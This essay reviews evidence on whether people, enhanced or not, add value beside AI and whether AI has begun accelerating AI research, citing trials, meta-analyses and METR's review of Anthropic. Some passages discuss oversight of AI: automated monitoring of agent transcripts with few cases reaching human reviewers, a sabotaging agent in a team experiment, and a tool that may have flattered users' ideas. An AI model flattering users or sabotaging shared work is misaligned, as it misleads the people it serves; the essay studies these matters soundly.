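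The randomised experiments were short and mostly involved learners, so they don't show how ten years of AI assistance would affect a scientist. But they suggest that amplification can weaken the human skills it depends on. A software team that saves time by letting AI write its code may train fewer people who can find mistakes in it, even as it has more code to check. We need separate evidence, from mixed teams, to judge whether people working with AI outperform AI alone.

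### The problem of unequal speeds

Developers improve AI within months, while the stronger biological methods need decades. Suppose the machines' capability grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate Tadepalli estimated for the efficiency of AI software, which is about 1.3 doublings a year. For people's research output to rise 15% with each doubling, it would have to grow by about 20% a year, or roughly forty-fold over the twenty years a selected embryo takes to reach adulthood. All estimates of the gains from embryo selection are far smaller.

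The partnership drives acceleration only if human judgement remains valuable and people improve quickly enough to keep up with the machines. If researchers are hard to replace but improve only a little, they would again limit the pace of progress and fall further behind the machines every year. Laboratories have little reason to wait for upgraded researchers if machines can easily replace them, and the cycle of improvement would then continue without them.

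Vinge (2010) also came to see the imbalance, remarking that biological life "doesn't have legs" in this context. He noted that in a network of people and computers, the human side is limited to a few billion people, while the machine side has much more room to grow.

Defenders of the partnership can answer that enhanced people need not stay biological. An emulated researcher would speed up with every new computer, and an implant's electronics would improve like those of any other device. In a small example from the trial by Card and colleagues, new software made the signals from the man's brain easier to translate and reduced the time he spent recalibrating the system, even though his electrodes stayed the same.

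That reply works better for emulations than for implants. If an implant did half of someone's thinking and her neurons did the rest, even an infinitely fast implant would only double her speed, because her neurons would take as long as before. Emulations have no such limit, but they don't exist yet, and AI would keep improving while scientists developed them. If AI reached human level first, it would already be helping to improve itself by the time emulated people joined the work.

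Pearce argues that AI will help close the gap, because smarter software lets people run simulated experiments on their own genes, and those enhanced people can then write better software. This is plausible for analytical work. AI might design a better polygenic score, trace neurons in a brain scan or suggest how to turn stem cells into eggs. It could do much less to shorten the twenty years a child needs to grow up, or a trial that has to follow volunteers for a decade to see whether a treatment harms them. The help also comes late, since AI has to become very capable before it can speed up the slower work of enhancing humans.

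A more modest defence is that people would not need to match the machines' speed if they only decided what was worth doing. Vinge paraphrases the writer David Brin's suggestion that computers could act as an extra layer of the brain and supply processing power, while the biological part supplies desires and goals.

Having people choose the goals would keep them in charge, but it gives up most of the premise, because choosing goals doesn't obviously require a higher IQ. It can also become a slow step, like the decisions in the 100-day project. A director could set broader goals and choose less often, but then the machines would decide more of what the goals meant in practice.

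Vinge (2005) gave a reason to pursue amplification that doesn't depend on winning this race. He thought it might let researchers keep up as events approached a runaway, so that they could think about what was happening and keep some control over it, even if they didn't slow it down. To do that, they would need to understand the machines well enough, and for long enough, to notice when something was going wrong, but they wouldn't have to improve as fast as the machines did.

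## Do people and AI achieve more together than apart?

Upgraded researchers might contribute something valuable even if they could not keep pace with the machines. The partnership argument depends on that contribution, since its premise is that people and capable AI achieve more together than either would alone. Nobody has tested this premise with upgraded humans, so the evidence comes from ordinary people working with existing AI and from AI systems working in teams.

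### Two ways to judge a partnership

Suppose a chemist picks the more promising of two molecules 60% of the time, an AI system does so 80% of the time, and the chemist does so 75% of the time when she can see the system's advice. Researchers call her improvement augmentation. But the laboratory would do better if it let the system choose alone. Researchers call the result synergy only when the pair does better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

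The partnership argument depends on synergy, meaning that people and AI together do better than either would alone. If the combination beats people alone but not AI alone, a laboratory in a hurry would do best to leave people out. It might keep them anyway, because the law requires a responsible person or because nobody fully trusts the AI's aims, but its work would probably be slower.

A person can also add to total output without improving any single answer. If compute is scarce, a person who takes over a few tasks frees the machines for others, even if the machines would have done every task better. Her contribution is worth the computing she saves, so if AI could do her day's work with ten dollars of computing, she adds about as much that day as another ten dollars of computing would.

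### Knowing when the machine is wrong

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Most of the AI systems were older kinds that classify or predict, and in more than 95% of cases a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice.

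The differences here are in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores are spread. On average, pairs of a person and an AI beat people alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of whichever partner did better alone. On tasks that involved choosing between set options, pairs fell 0.27 short of the better partner. They beat the better partner by 0.19 on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, but only 34 results covered such tasks and the gain could have been chance.

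The relative strength of the partners made a larger difference. When the person alone was better than the AI alone, the pair beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the pair fell 0.54 short of it. In one set of experiments with the same design throughout, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and to identify birds in photographs:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
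| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People and AI had much to gain from working together on both tasks. If they made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right about 88% of the time on the reviews and 95% on the birds. The people looking at birds achieved most of that possible gain, but those reading reviews made the AI's results worse. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI.

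A person's value as a checker depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose a reviewer corrects 80% of an AI system's mistakes but also spoils 10% of its correct answers. If the system alone is right 73% of the time, she raises that to about 87%. If it is right 95% of the time, she lowers it to about 90%, because she has few mistakes to find and many correct answers to spoil. To avoid lowering the 95% figure, she could spoil at most about 4% of the correct answers, and with a system that is right 99% of the time, the limit would be below 1%.

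In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest chess player, drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult computers. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without them. In 2005 an online tournament admitted any mixture of people and machines, and two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won it ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov thought the amateurs won because they had a better method for using their programs and comparing the results.

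For some years a good human partner seemed to make a chess program stronger. But the programs kept improving, and by the late 2010s a person who overruled one was usually making a mistake. In correspondence chess, where players can consult programs for days before each move, nearly all top-level games now end in draws, so it is hard to tell from the results whether people still add anything. Chess may have reached this stage unusually early, because programs can learn from millions of games, while nobody can repeat a drug development programme millions of times.

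The earlier gains had come in creative tasks, so there was some reason to expect people to work better with generative AI, which produces text, images and code. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Where researchers had also tested the AI alone, the pair did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

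Only 54 of the 451 experiments allowed this second comparison, so most of the recent research doesn't show whether the people were needed. AI agents also did nearly all the searching and reading for the analysis, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. Leaving out unusual experiments reduces the shortfall to 0.20. The method may still exaggerate it slightly, because one partner can score better in a small experiment partly by luck. Even so, the two analyses agree on the direction despite covering different generations of AI.

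In the 2026 analysis, pairs did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, perhaps because neither had to decide whether to overrule the other. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other differences between the experiments could explain this. In the earlier analysis, only three experiments had assigned separate parts in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to count as evidence.

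### Gains at work

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has run two trials with software developers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first. The researchers asked 16 developers to list tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years, then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it made tasks take 19% longer, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. Afterwards, they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

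METR (2025) considered the misjudgement a more robust finding than the slowdown. The developers knew their code very well, so they needed less help than most programmers. One participant also admitted, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, to holding back tasks from the study that felt too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI.

That problem grew worse in the follow-up, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. According to METR (2026), AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the newcomers, but neither figure was clearly different from zero. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they were withholding some tasks they did not want to do without AI. Others declined to take part at all, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Developers who ran several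 agents at once struggled to say how long any one task had taken.

METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than its estimates, because the missing tasks were those where people expected AI to help most. That seems right, though the first trial is a reason to be cautious about developers' expectations. In a separate survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered how badly people had judged their own speed before.

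Neither trial measured what the AI could have done alone, and neither did the best-known field experiment on teamwork, *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied 791 Procter & Gamble employees at one-day online workshops in 2024. They randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and one from the commercial side. Everybody worked on real product problems from their own part of the business, and experts scored the proposals without knowing who had produced them.

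| Arrangement | Quality compared with one person without AI | Share of proposals in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| One person, no AI | – | 5.8% |
| Two people, no AI | +0.24 standard deviations | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | 15% |

Individuals with AI did at least as well as pairs without it. Adding a second person to someone using AI barely improved average quality, but pairs with AI produced the most proposals in the top tenth. This could matter a great deal if progress depends on a few exceptional ideas. However, the difference in top-tenth proposals between pairs and individuals with AI narrowly missed statistical significance, and it was not one of the study's main questions.

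The experiment also suggests that using AI may weaken human judgement, which many people expect to remain valuable. Participants first wrote five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, compared with 37% for people who used AI and 20% for random choice. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the tool may have praised people's first thoughts too readily, or that people understood ideas less well when they had not worked them out themselves. The AI groups still produced better proposals because their ideas were better from the start.

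Many participants kept more than three-quarters of GPT-4's sentences in their final proposals. GPT-4 might therefore have scored nearly as well on its own, but the experiment did not test this.

### Why large teams slow down

A drug programme needs hundreds of people, so it also matters how well large groups work together. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large IBM operating system, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The newcomers need training, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed.

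Each of n workers could talk to n − 1 others. Multiplying these numbers counts every pair twice, so the number of possible pairs is

n(n−1)/2

Ten workers have 45 possible pairs and 100 have 4,950, so a team ten times as large has 110 times as many connections.

Suppose each person on a team works 40 hours a week and spends half an hour of it keeping up with each colleague. Ten people spend 4.5 hours each on this and have 355 hours left between them for other work. As the team grows, that total peaks at 820 hours with about 40 people and then falls. With 80 people, each has half an hour left, so the whole team has 40 hours for other work, the same as one person working alone.

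Real organisations avoid this because most pairs of people never need to talk. A company might divide 100 people into ten teams of ten and let only the team leaders talk across teams. This leaves 45 pairs within each team and 45 among the leaders, or 495 in all. If each pair talks for half an hour a week, the company has about 3,500 hours left for other work.

Division of labour also reduces how much people need to tell each other. Two engineers who have agreed how their parts of a program will exchange data can work separately for weeks. But news from one team reaches another through their two leaders, who may leave out an important detail or be too busy to pass the news on quickly. If the work turns out to have been divided wrongly, people on separate teams have to start talking to each other directly.

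### Teams of AI agents

AI agents, which work through tasks in steps using tools such as search engines, face similar problems. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four on six kinds of task. Some teams had a coordinator directing the other agents, some had all the agents talk to one another, and some did both. In the remaining teams, the agents worked separately and simply put their results together. Every arrangement had roughly the same computing budget. The table shows average success rates for five of the tasks.

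| Task | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Research on the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office work | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Making objects in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Teams did well at financial analysis because the work divides easily. One agent could read the news, another could read the company's official filings, and a third could study the company's operations before a coordinator combined the results. In Minecraft, a building game, each step depends on the last. A single agent could look up a recipe, arrange the materials and make the object in three turns. The teams split steps such as looking up the recipe into separate jobs and used much of their budget on messages about those jobs.

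Across all six tasks, using a team had an average effect close to zero. Teams seldom helped when a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If that threshold holds for newer models, teams will lose their advantage on many tasks as individual agents improve, although people will also give agents harder tasks.

Because the budgets were equal, Kim and colleagues tested how best to organise a fixed amount of computing. A company that adds agents usually adds computing as well, so it might finish more work even where these teams did worse.

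A team of AI agents can also fail to use what one member knows. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, let four models discuss a problem for four rounds and then took a majority vote. On sets of difficult questions, the teams scored between 6.3% and 41.1% below their best member, even when the researchers told them which member was the expert. The expert could be a different model on each question, so this is a demanding comparison.

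The models could usually identify the expert on their team but compromised with the other members anyway, and the expert had even less influence in larger teams. In older experiments, groups of people generally performed as well as their expert once they knew who it was. Because the models compromised, a member instructed to sabotage the team did little damage.

Other researchers have found similar problems. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites several studies in which the benefit of extra agents levelled off or reversed, because agents repeated one another's work and spent more effort on coordination. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) adds a problem familiar from large computer networks, where stragglers hold up the rest of the group. If each of 20 agents independently has a 95% chance of finishing on time and the next step needs all their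 results, that step has only a 36% chance of starting on time.

### Would copies coordinate better?

People who expect machines to be better than humans at coordinating can reply that these were early teams of models that nobody had trained to work together. Software can also be copied. A company that needs a hundred more toxicologists has to wait years for universities to train them, but a developer with enough computers can start a hundred copies of a model in minutes. The copies begin with the same knowledge and use words the same way, so they should misunderstand each other less than strangers do. A retiring scientist can pass on only part of what she knows, but if the developer trains the model on what many copies have learned, every later copy benefits.

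Copies can also exchange long reports in seconds. If each pair in the earlier example needed three minutes a week instead of half an hour, the best size for a fully connected team would rise from about 40 to about 400. There would still be a limit, so a million agents would need some kind of hierarchy, or work that divides so well that most of them wouldn't need to communicate with each other.

Copies of an AI model can't easily share what they learn. Retraining the model takes time, and until that is done the copies have to pass on discoveries as written notes. Reading the notes leaves each copy with less of its budget for its own work.

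Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose five workers each answer a question correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. If they are copies that always make the same errors, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and their agreement may create false confidence. A company that asked a hundred copies which protein a new drug should block might get the same wrong answer from all of them and discover the error only after years of trials.

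Using different models helps only if they fail in different ways. For their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues had a Claude model check GPT models' decisions about which abstracts to keep, and it agreed with 90% of them. They caution that models from different families may make similar errors, so agreement does not prove the answer is right.

A person or a machine therefore has to check the work. Kim and colleagues estimated how much extra work errors caused in each kind of team, on a scale where a single agent scores 1. Separate agents that never checked each other scored 17.2, while teams with a coordinator scored 4.4. The effect on finished work was much smaller, with teams failing 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. Checking takes little effort when a computer can do it, such as by running a program to see whether it works. When checking needs human attention, as code review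 often does, adding agents can lengthen the queue of work waiting for review.

People may still be useful beside machines that are better on average, because the machines share errors and people may make different ones. But a different opinion helps only if someone can tell when it is right. The people reading hotel reviews must sometimes have been right when the AI was wrong, yet the human-AI pairs still did worse than the AI alone.

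### From ordinary people to upgraded ones

In the 2024 analysis, pairs gained when the person was the stronger partner. This suggests that upgrading people could turn losses into gains, but the experiments didn't test that, because they compared different people doing different tasks and nobody in them became more able. An upgrade would also have to make people more capable than post-Turing AI, which would itself keep improving.

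Upgraded people might be able to help without being better at everything, by taking the parts of a project where AI remains weak or by becoming better at recognising its mistakes. In the earlier example, a reviewer who spoiled 2% of the correct answers instead of 10% would raise the system's accuracy from 95% to about 97%. No experiment has shown whether a higher IQ or a better memory would produce that skill. It may depend more on experience of how a particular system fails, and that experience becomes outdated when the system changes.

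Comparisons between more and less experienced people give little guidance. At Procter & Gamble, AI raised the quality of individual proposals by 0.43 standard deviations among employees who regularly developed products and by 0.32 among those who didn't, a difference well within the margin of error. AI therefore helped the experienced employees too, but METR's first group of developers were also experts, and the tools of early 2025 slowed them down.

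A better reason to expect upgraded people to help is that smaller teams need less coordination. If five people could do the work of ten, there would be 10 pairs of people to coordinate instead of 45. An ethics committee or a trial team might then reach agreement much sooner, even if nobody on it spoke or read any faster. But AI can also make teams smaller, as it did when one person using GPT-4 matched two colleagues working without it.

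## Has AI begun to speed up AI research?

AI research has a shorter feedback loop than drug development or chip design. A programmer at an AI company can use a new model to help build the next one soon after its training ends, without waiting for patients to recover or children to grow up. If progress has begun to speed itself up anywhere, the effect should appear first in AI research.

In 2026 AI companies published many figures that seem to show AI speeding up AI research. They measure four things: how much of the code AI writes, how fast it completes a set task, how much of the research it leads, and how quickly the models improve. Only the last tests the claim directly, since the other three can rise steeply without models improving any faster.

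### A busier laboratory

Suppose a laboratory improves its models in rounds of 20 weeks. In each round, its researchers spend five weeks writing code, three weeks deciding what to try and interpreting the results, and twelve weeks waiting for experiments to run. If an AI system then writes 90% of their code and makes coding ten times faster, coding takes half a week. Each round now takes 15.5 weeks, so the laboratory works about 1.3 times as fast.

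The researchers also give the AI jobs that nobody had time for, such as tidying up old programs. If they still lead their usual 100 projects a year and the AI leads another 300 small ones, the AI leads three-quarters of all projects without having taken over any of theirs.

The models may still improve no faster than before, even though AI now writes most of the code, does so ten times faster and leads 75% of the projects. If problems have become harder and each round brings 22.5% less improvement, the shorter rounds only make up for the loss.

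AI research can also speed up for reasons other than help from AI, such as a larger supply of chips or a good idea from a person.

### Code and a set task

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the most detailed figures on code. As of May 2026, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code that staff merged into its main codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025.

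Such percentages depend on which code one counts. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. When articles later reported him as saying that this had happened at Anthropic, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed the claim. Anthropic now says that its leaders' estimate of 90% or more includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only production code.

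The amount of code per engineer stayed constant from 2021 to 2024. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Demirer and colleagues' results from GitHub support this, since releases there rose far less than lines of code.

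Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that an eightfold rise in lines of code still implies a large gain. If the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones, coding agents more than double a researcher's total output in every economic model he considers. For example, suppose research output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power 0.4, and everything else stays the same. Eight times as much code then gives 8^0.4, or about 2.3, times as much research. The weak point is the assumption that AI's code is as concise as a person's. Kwa says some of his colleagues disagree with him.

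People also report a larger gain in speed than in the value of their work. Respondents to METR's survey thought AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, but their median estimate for speed was a threefold gain. Speed can increase more than value when some of the extra work isn't needed.

Anthropic tests each new Claude model on a task that is closer to research. Claude is given code that trains a small AI system and asked for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

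Comparing the models is useful because they all start from the same code. But the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient that code was, and Anthropic warns against expecting the same gain in real training. Good engineers have usually spent months improving a company's own training code, so there is much less inefficiency to remove. The task also suits AI unusually well, because the goal never changes and a computer can measure success.

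### Research that AI leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, from AL0, where AI does none of the work, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

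By this measure, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work. None of the work was fully autonomous, as Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* also reports.

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, which it used its own models to rate. Even if the ratings are right, the share of work that AI leads doesn't measure how much that work improved the next model. The 300 small jobs in the imagined laboratory resemble a real case from April 2026, when Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do this. Anthropic cites the fixes as work that would not otherwise have happened, so they add to Claude's share without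 freeing much of anybody's time.

A project that Anthropic published the same month is a better example of research. It tested whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The researchers measured the gap between how well the weak supervisor did by itself and how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. Two people working for about a week closed 23% of the gap. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

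OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, under human direction. But in the company's data, people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* cites the writer Theo Jaffee, who concludes from OpenAI's data that AI can't yet fully automate even smaller research tasks. A system that needs help on most half-day tasks can still be useful, but the time people have to supervise it limits how much a laboratory can use it.

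All these figures come from the companies. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues ran an independent test, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 two questions from unpublished research for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Kirgis's team tried one of the questions again with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

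Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail, but the contrast with Anthropic's project is informative. Claude's agents did very well when they had a score to improve, while the agents in the independent test had to satisfy experts in the subject. Much of AI research is like the independent test, because someone has to decide whether a result means anything before the company spends money on it.

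### Has the pace risen?

Progress sped up before AI was doing much of the research. Epoch AI compared trends on four measures of AI ability. On three, "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in text before answering, brought a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth, based on the WeirdML test, showed no acceleration. Around the same time, developers also gave models more computing power to answer questions and used more reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Any of these changes could have sped up progress without AI doing research.

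A single impressive model does not necessarily show that AI is speeding up AI research. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes the sudden jump that came with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, done without significant help from the models available at the time. It could not publish the details, so outsiders have to take most of this on trust.

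Over the summer, Anthropic began to report a larger contribution from AI. In its August risk report, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In September, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document released with the model, in which it found no sustained doubling of pace attributable to AI. It did estimate a speedup of at least 1.5 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on the blog thezvi.

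On 5 November 2026, METR published the most thorough outside investigation so far, after spending eleven weeks examining Anthropic's records and interviewing staff. It measured progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

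Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR put the acceleration at 1.3 to 3 times for work on well-defined tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025. This range reflects METR's overall judgement and allows for more than statistical error. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, but called this figure very uncertain.

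These findings are consistent with what Anthropic said in September. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI by itself would have raised the pace to about 1.7, which is a large effect but less than a doubling.

The contrast with people's own estimates is even larger. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. An engineer who finishes her part faster may still have to wait for a colleague or for chips.

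Even the estimate of 1.9 has problems. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and AI developers can improve performance on these more easily than on others. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster by comparison. The result also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and that its rate otherwise did not change.

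Readers can't check the most important evidence because Anthropic removed it before publication. Infobae reports that the cuts included most of what METR had found most useful. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to verify, but said publishing the causes of the speedup would help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was helping.

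METR has criticised Anthropic's reasoning before, which is some reason to trust its independence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, points out how hard it is to get accurate answers from staff surveys. It also objects that research might accelerate substantially before AI could do all of it. If METR's November estimate is right, that acceleration has now happened.

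The wider problem is that companies decide what to reveal. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says the evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track measures such as the share of research spending that goes on capital rather than people. If AI were replacing researchers, spending should shift from salaries to computing, and that shift is harder to exaggerate than an answer in a Slack poll.

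METR's comparison of the two periods also can't show that the loop sustains itself, because Anthropic's computing power kept growing. Burtsev adds that a loop just past the threshold would at first be hard to tell from ordinary rapid progress, so the present figures can't rule one out either.

### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself, and he expects progress to be extremely fast compared with almost any other technology. But he estimates that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that it had about three-fifths of the strength it needed. Both estimates depend on how much a better model increases research output, which has been poorly measured.

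Naam's reasons, as Noahpinion summarises them, are that AI can still automate only short pieces of research and that each gain in ability speeds up research by less than the last. Further acceleration would therefore need exponentially more money and computing power. Naam also saw no sign yet that AI progress had begun to accelerate.

He wrote this in September, before METR's investigation came out, and his last point now looks weaker. METR's estimate, if correct, means that progress at one company had already sped up on models he couldn't see. The estimate is much weaker evidence against his argument about diminishing returns, because a company can nearly double its pace once and still find the next doubling harder.

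The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion from research spending. They accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress costs more than the last. One would expect costs to rise in this way if companies were paying for the acceleration with money from outside the loop.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam also considers whether large numbers of AI agents could make up for weak returns. He concludes that extra agents are useful mainly for solving many problems faster. They help much less with harder problems, where the gains shrink quickly and may stop altogether, though he admits that there is less experimental evidence than he would like. If he is right, the 30,000 agents that Anthropic had running at any one time in August could clear a huge backlog of small tasks without finding a new way to train a model.

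The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic because he thinks AI research resembles mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but by his account one has now solved a Millennium Prize problem, a famous question that carries a million-dollar prize. He expects the same combination of persistence and skill to bring a similar leap in AI's ability to improve itself.

Claude's results on the training-code task suggest that persistence helps in incremental AI research. But testing a new training method requires training a model with it, whereas a computer can check a formal proof without building anything.

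### Experiments need chips and time

Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 chips for research, and a useful experiment takes 100 of them for a week. It can run 100 experiments a week. If AI increases the number of promising ideas from 200 a week to 2,000, the laboratory can still test only 100 because it has no more chips than before, and the backlog of untested ideas grows much faster.

AI agents that do research also need chips to run, so each one a company runs leaves less computing power for experiments. Once researchers have chosen a method, the company needs more chips, for weeks or months, to train the full-sized model. Cunningham and colleagues treat computing for experiments, for running AI and for training as separate inputs, because a shortage of any one could hold back the others.

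Anthropic already has more ideas and projects than it can pursue. It expects that if AI did all of the research, the pace would depend entirely on available computing power and how quickly the systems found ways to use it better.

How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace extra computing. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in their 2025 paper *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, including their spending on researchers and computing. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two from how much more computing per researcher the companies bought as computing got cheaper.

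The first version of the estimate counted all the computing power available for research and gave an elasticity of about 2.6. The second version accounted for the growing size of the best models by measuring computing power as the number of experiments near that size a company could run, and it gave an elasticity of about zero.

The two versions disagree because the companies' computing power and their models grew together. If a laboratory gets 100 times as much computing power but its largest model also needs 100 times as much, it can run no more full-sized experiments than before. Computing power has therefore become plentiful in the first version but hasn't increased in the second.

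The difference matters a great deal for faster minds. In the substitution formula given earlier, with equal weights, ten times as much research work on the same chips raises output about 4.6-fold at an elasticity of 2.6 and not at all at an elasticity of zero. The data cover only four companies over about a decade, so it is difficult to say which version is closer to the truth.

People who expect rapid acceleration reply that better researchers need fewer chips for each discovery. If 5 of every 100 experiments lead to an improvement and a better researcher raises that to 10, she gets twice as many improvements from the same hardware. She might also notice after a day that an experiment is failing and stop it, or find a test that gives the same answer on a model a tenth of the size. Methods that need less compute help too. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training compute needed to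 match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026.

This reply is right but incomplete. It explains why the second version may be too pessimistic, but small experiments can mislead. The method that Claude's agents found for supervising a stronger model didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized systems, and much of the progress in AI came from methods that help mainly at large scale. A researcher who tests only small models could miss such a method. Better selection also has a limit, because if half of all experiments already succeed, even perfect judgement can at most double the success rate.

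METR's investigation somewhat supports the optimists. Anthropic's pace nearly doubled although its training compute grew no faster than before, so its researchers seem to have got more from each chip. But compute was still growing, so this doesn't show what would happen if that growth stopped. METR also saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about this several times and had little confidence in the conclusion.

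### Ordinary researchers with better tools

This evidence comes from ordinary researchers with better tools, not upgraded humans, so it tests only the AI half of the partnership argument. Staff at these companies told METR that AI still contributes to research mainly by assisting people rather than by working independently, though METR saw signs that independent contributions would soon matter more.

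Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck as the amount of code has grown. An automated system also checks what the company's AI agents have done. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of the most serious cases to people. Reviewers who could read ten times as fast would raise that number to about 500, which is still only 0.5% of the flagged transcripts.

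Upgraded researchers might contribute more by choosing what to work on. Anthropic considers people better than AI, for now, at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. These decisions become more important when chips are scarce, because each bad choice uses chips that someone else could have used for another experiment.

The company has begun to test AI on such decisions. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the person had done. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

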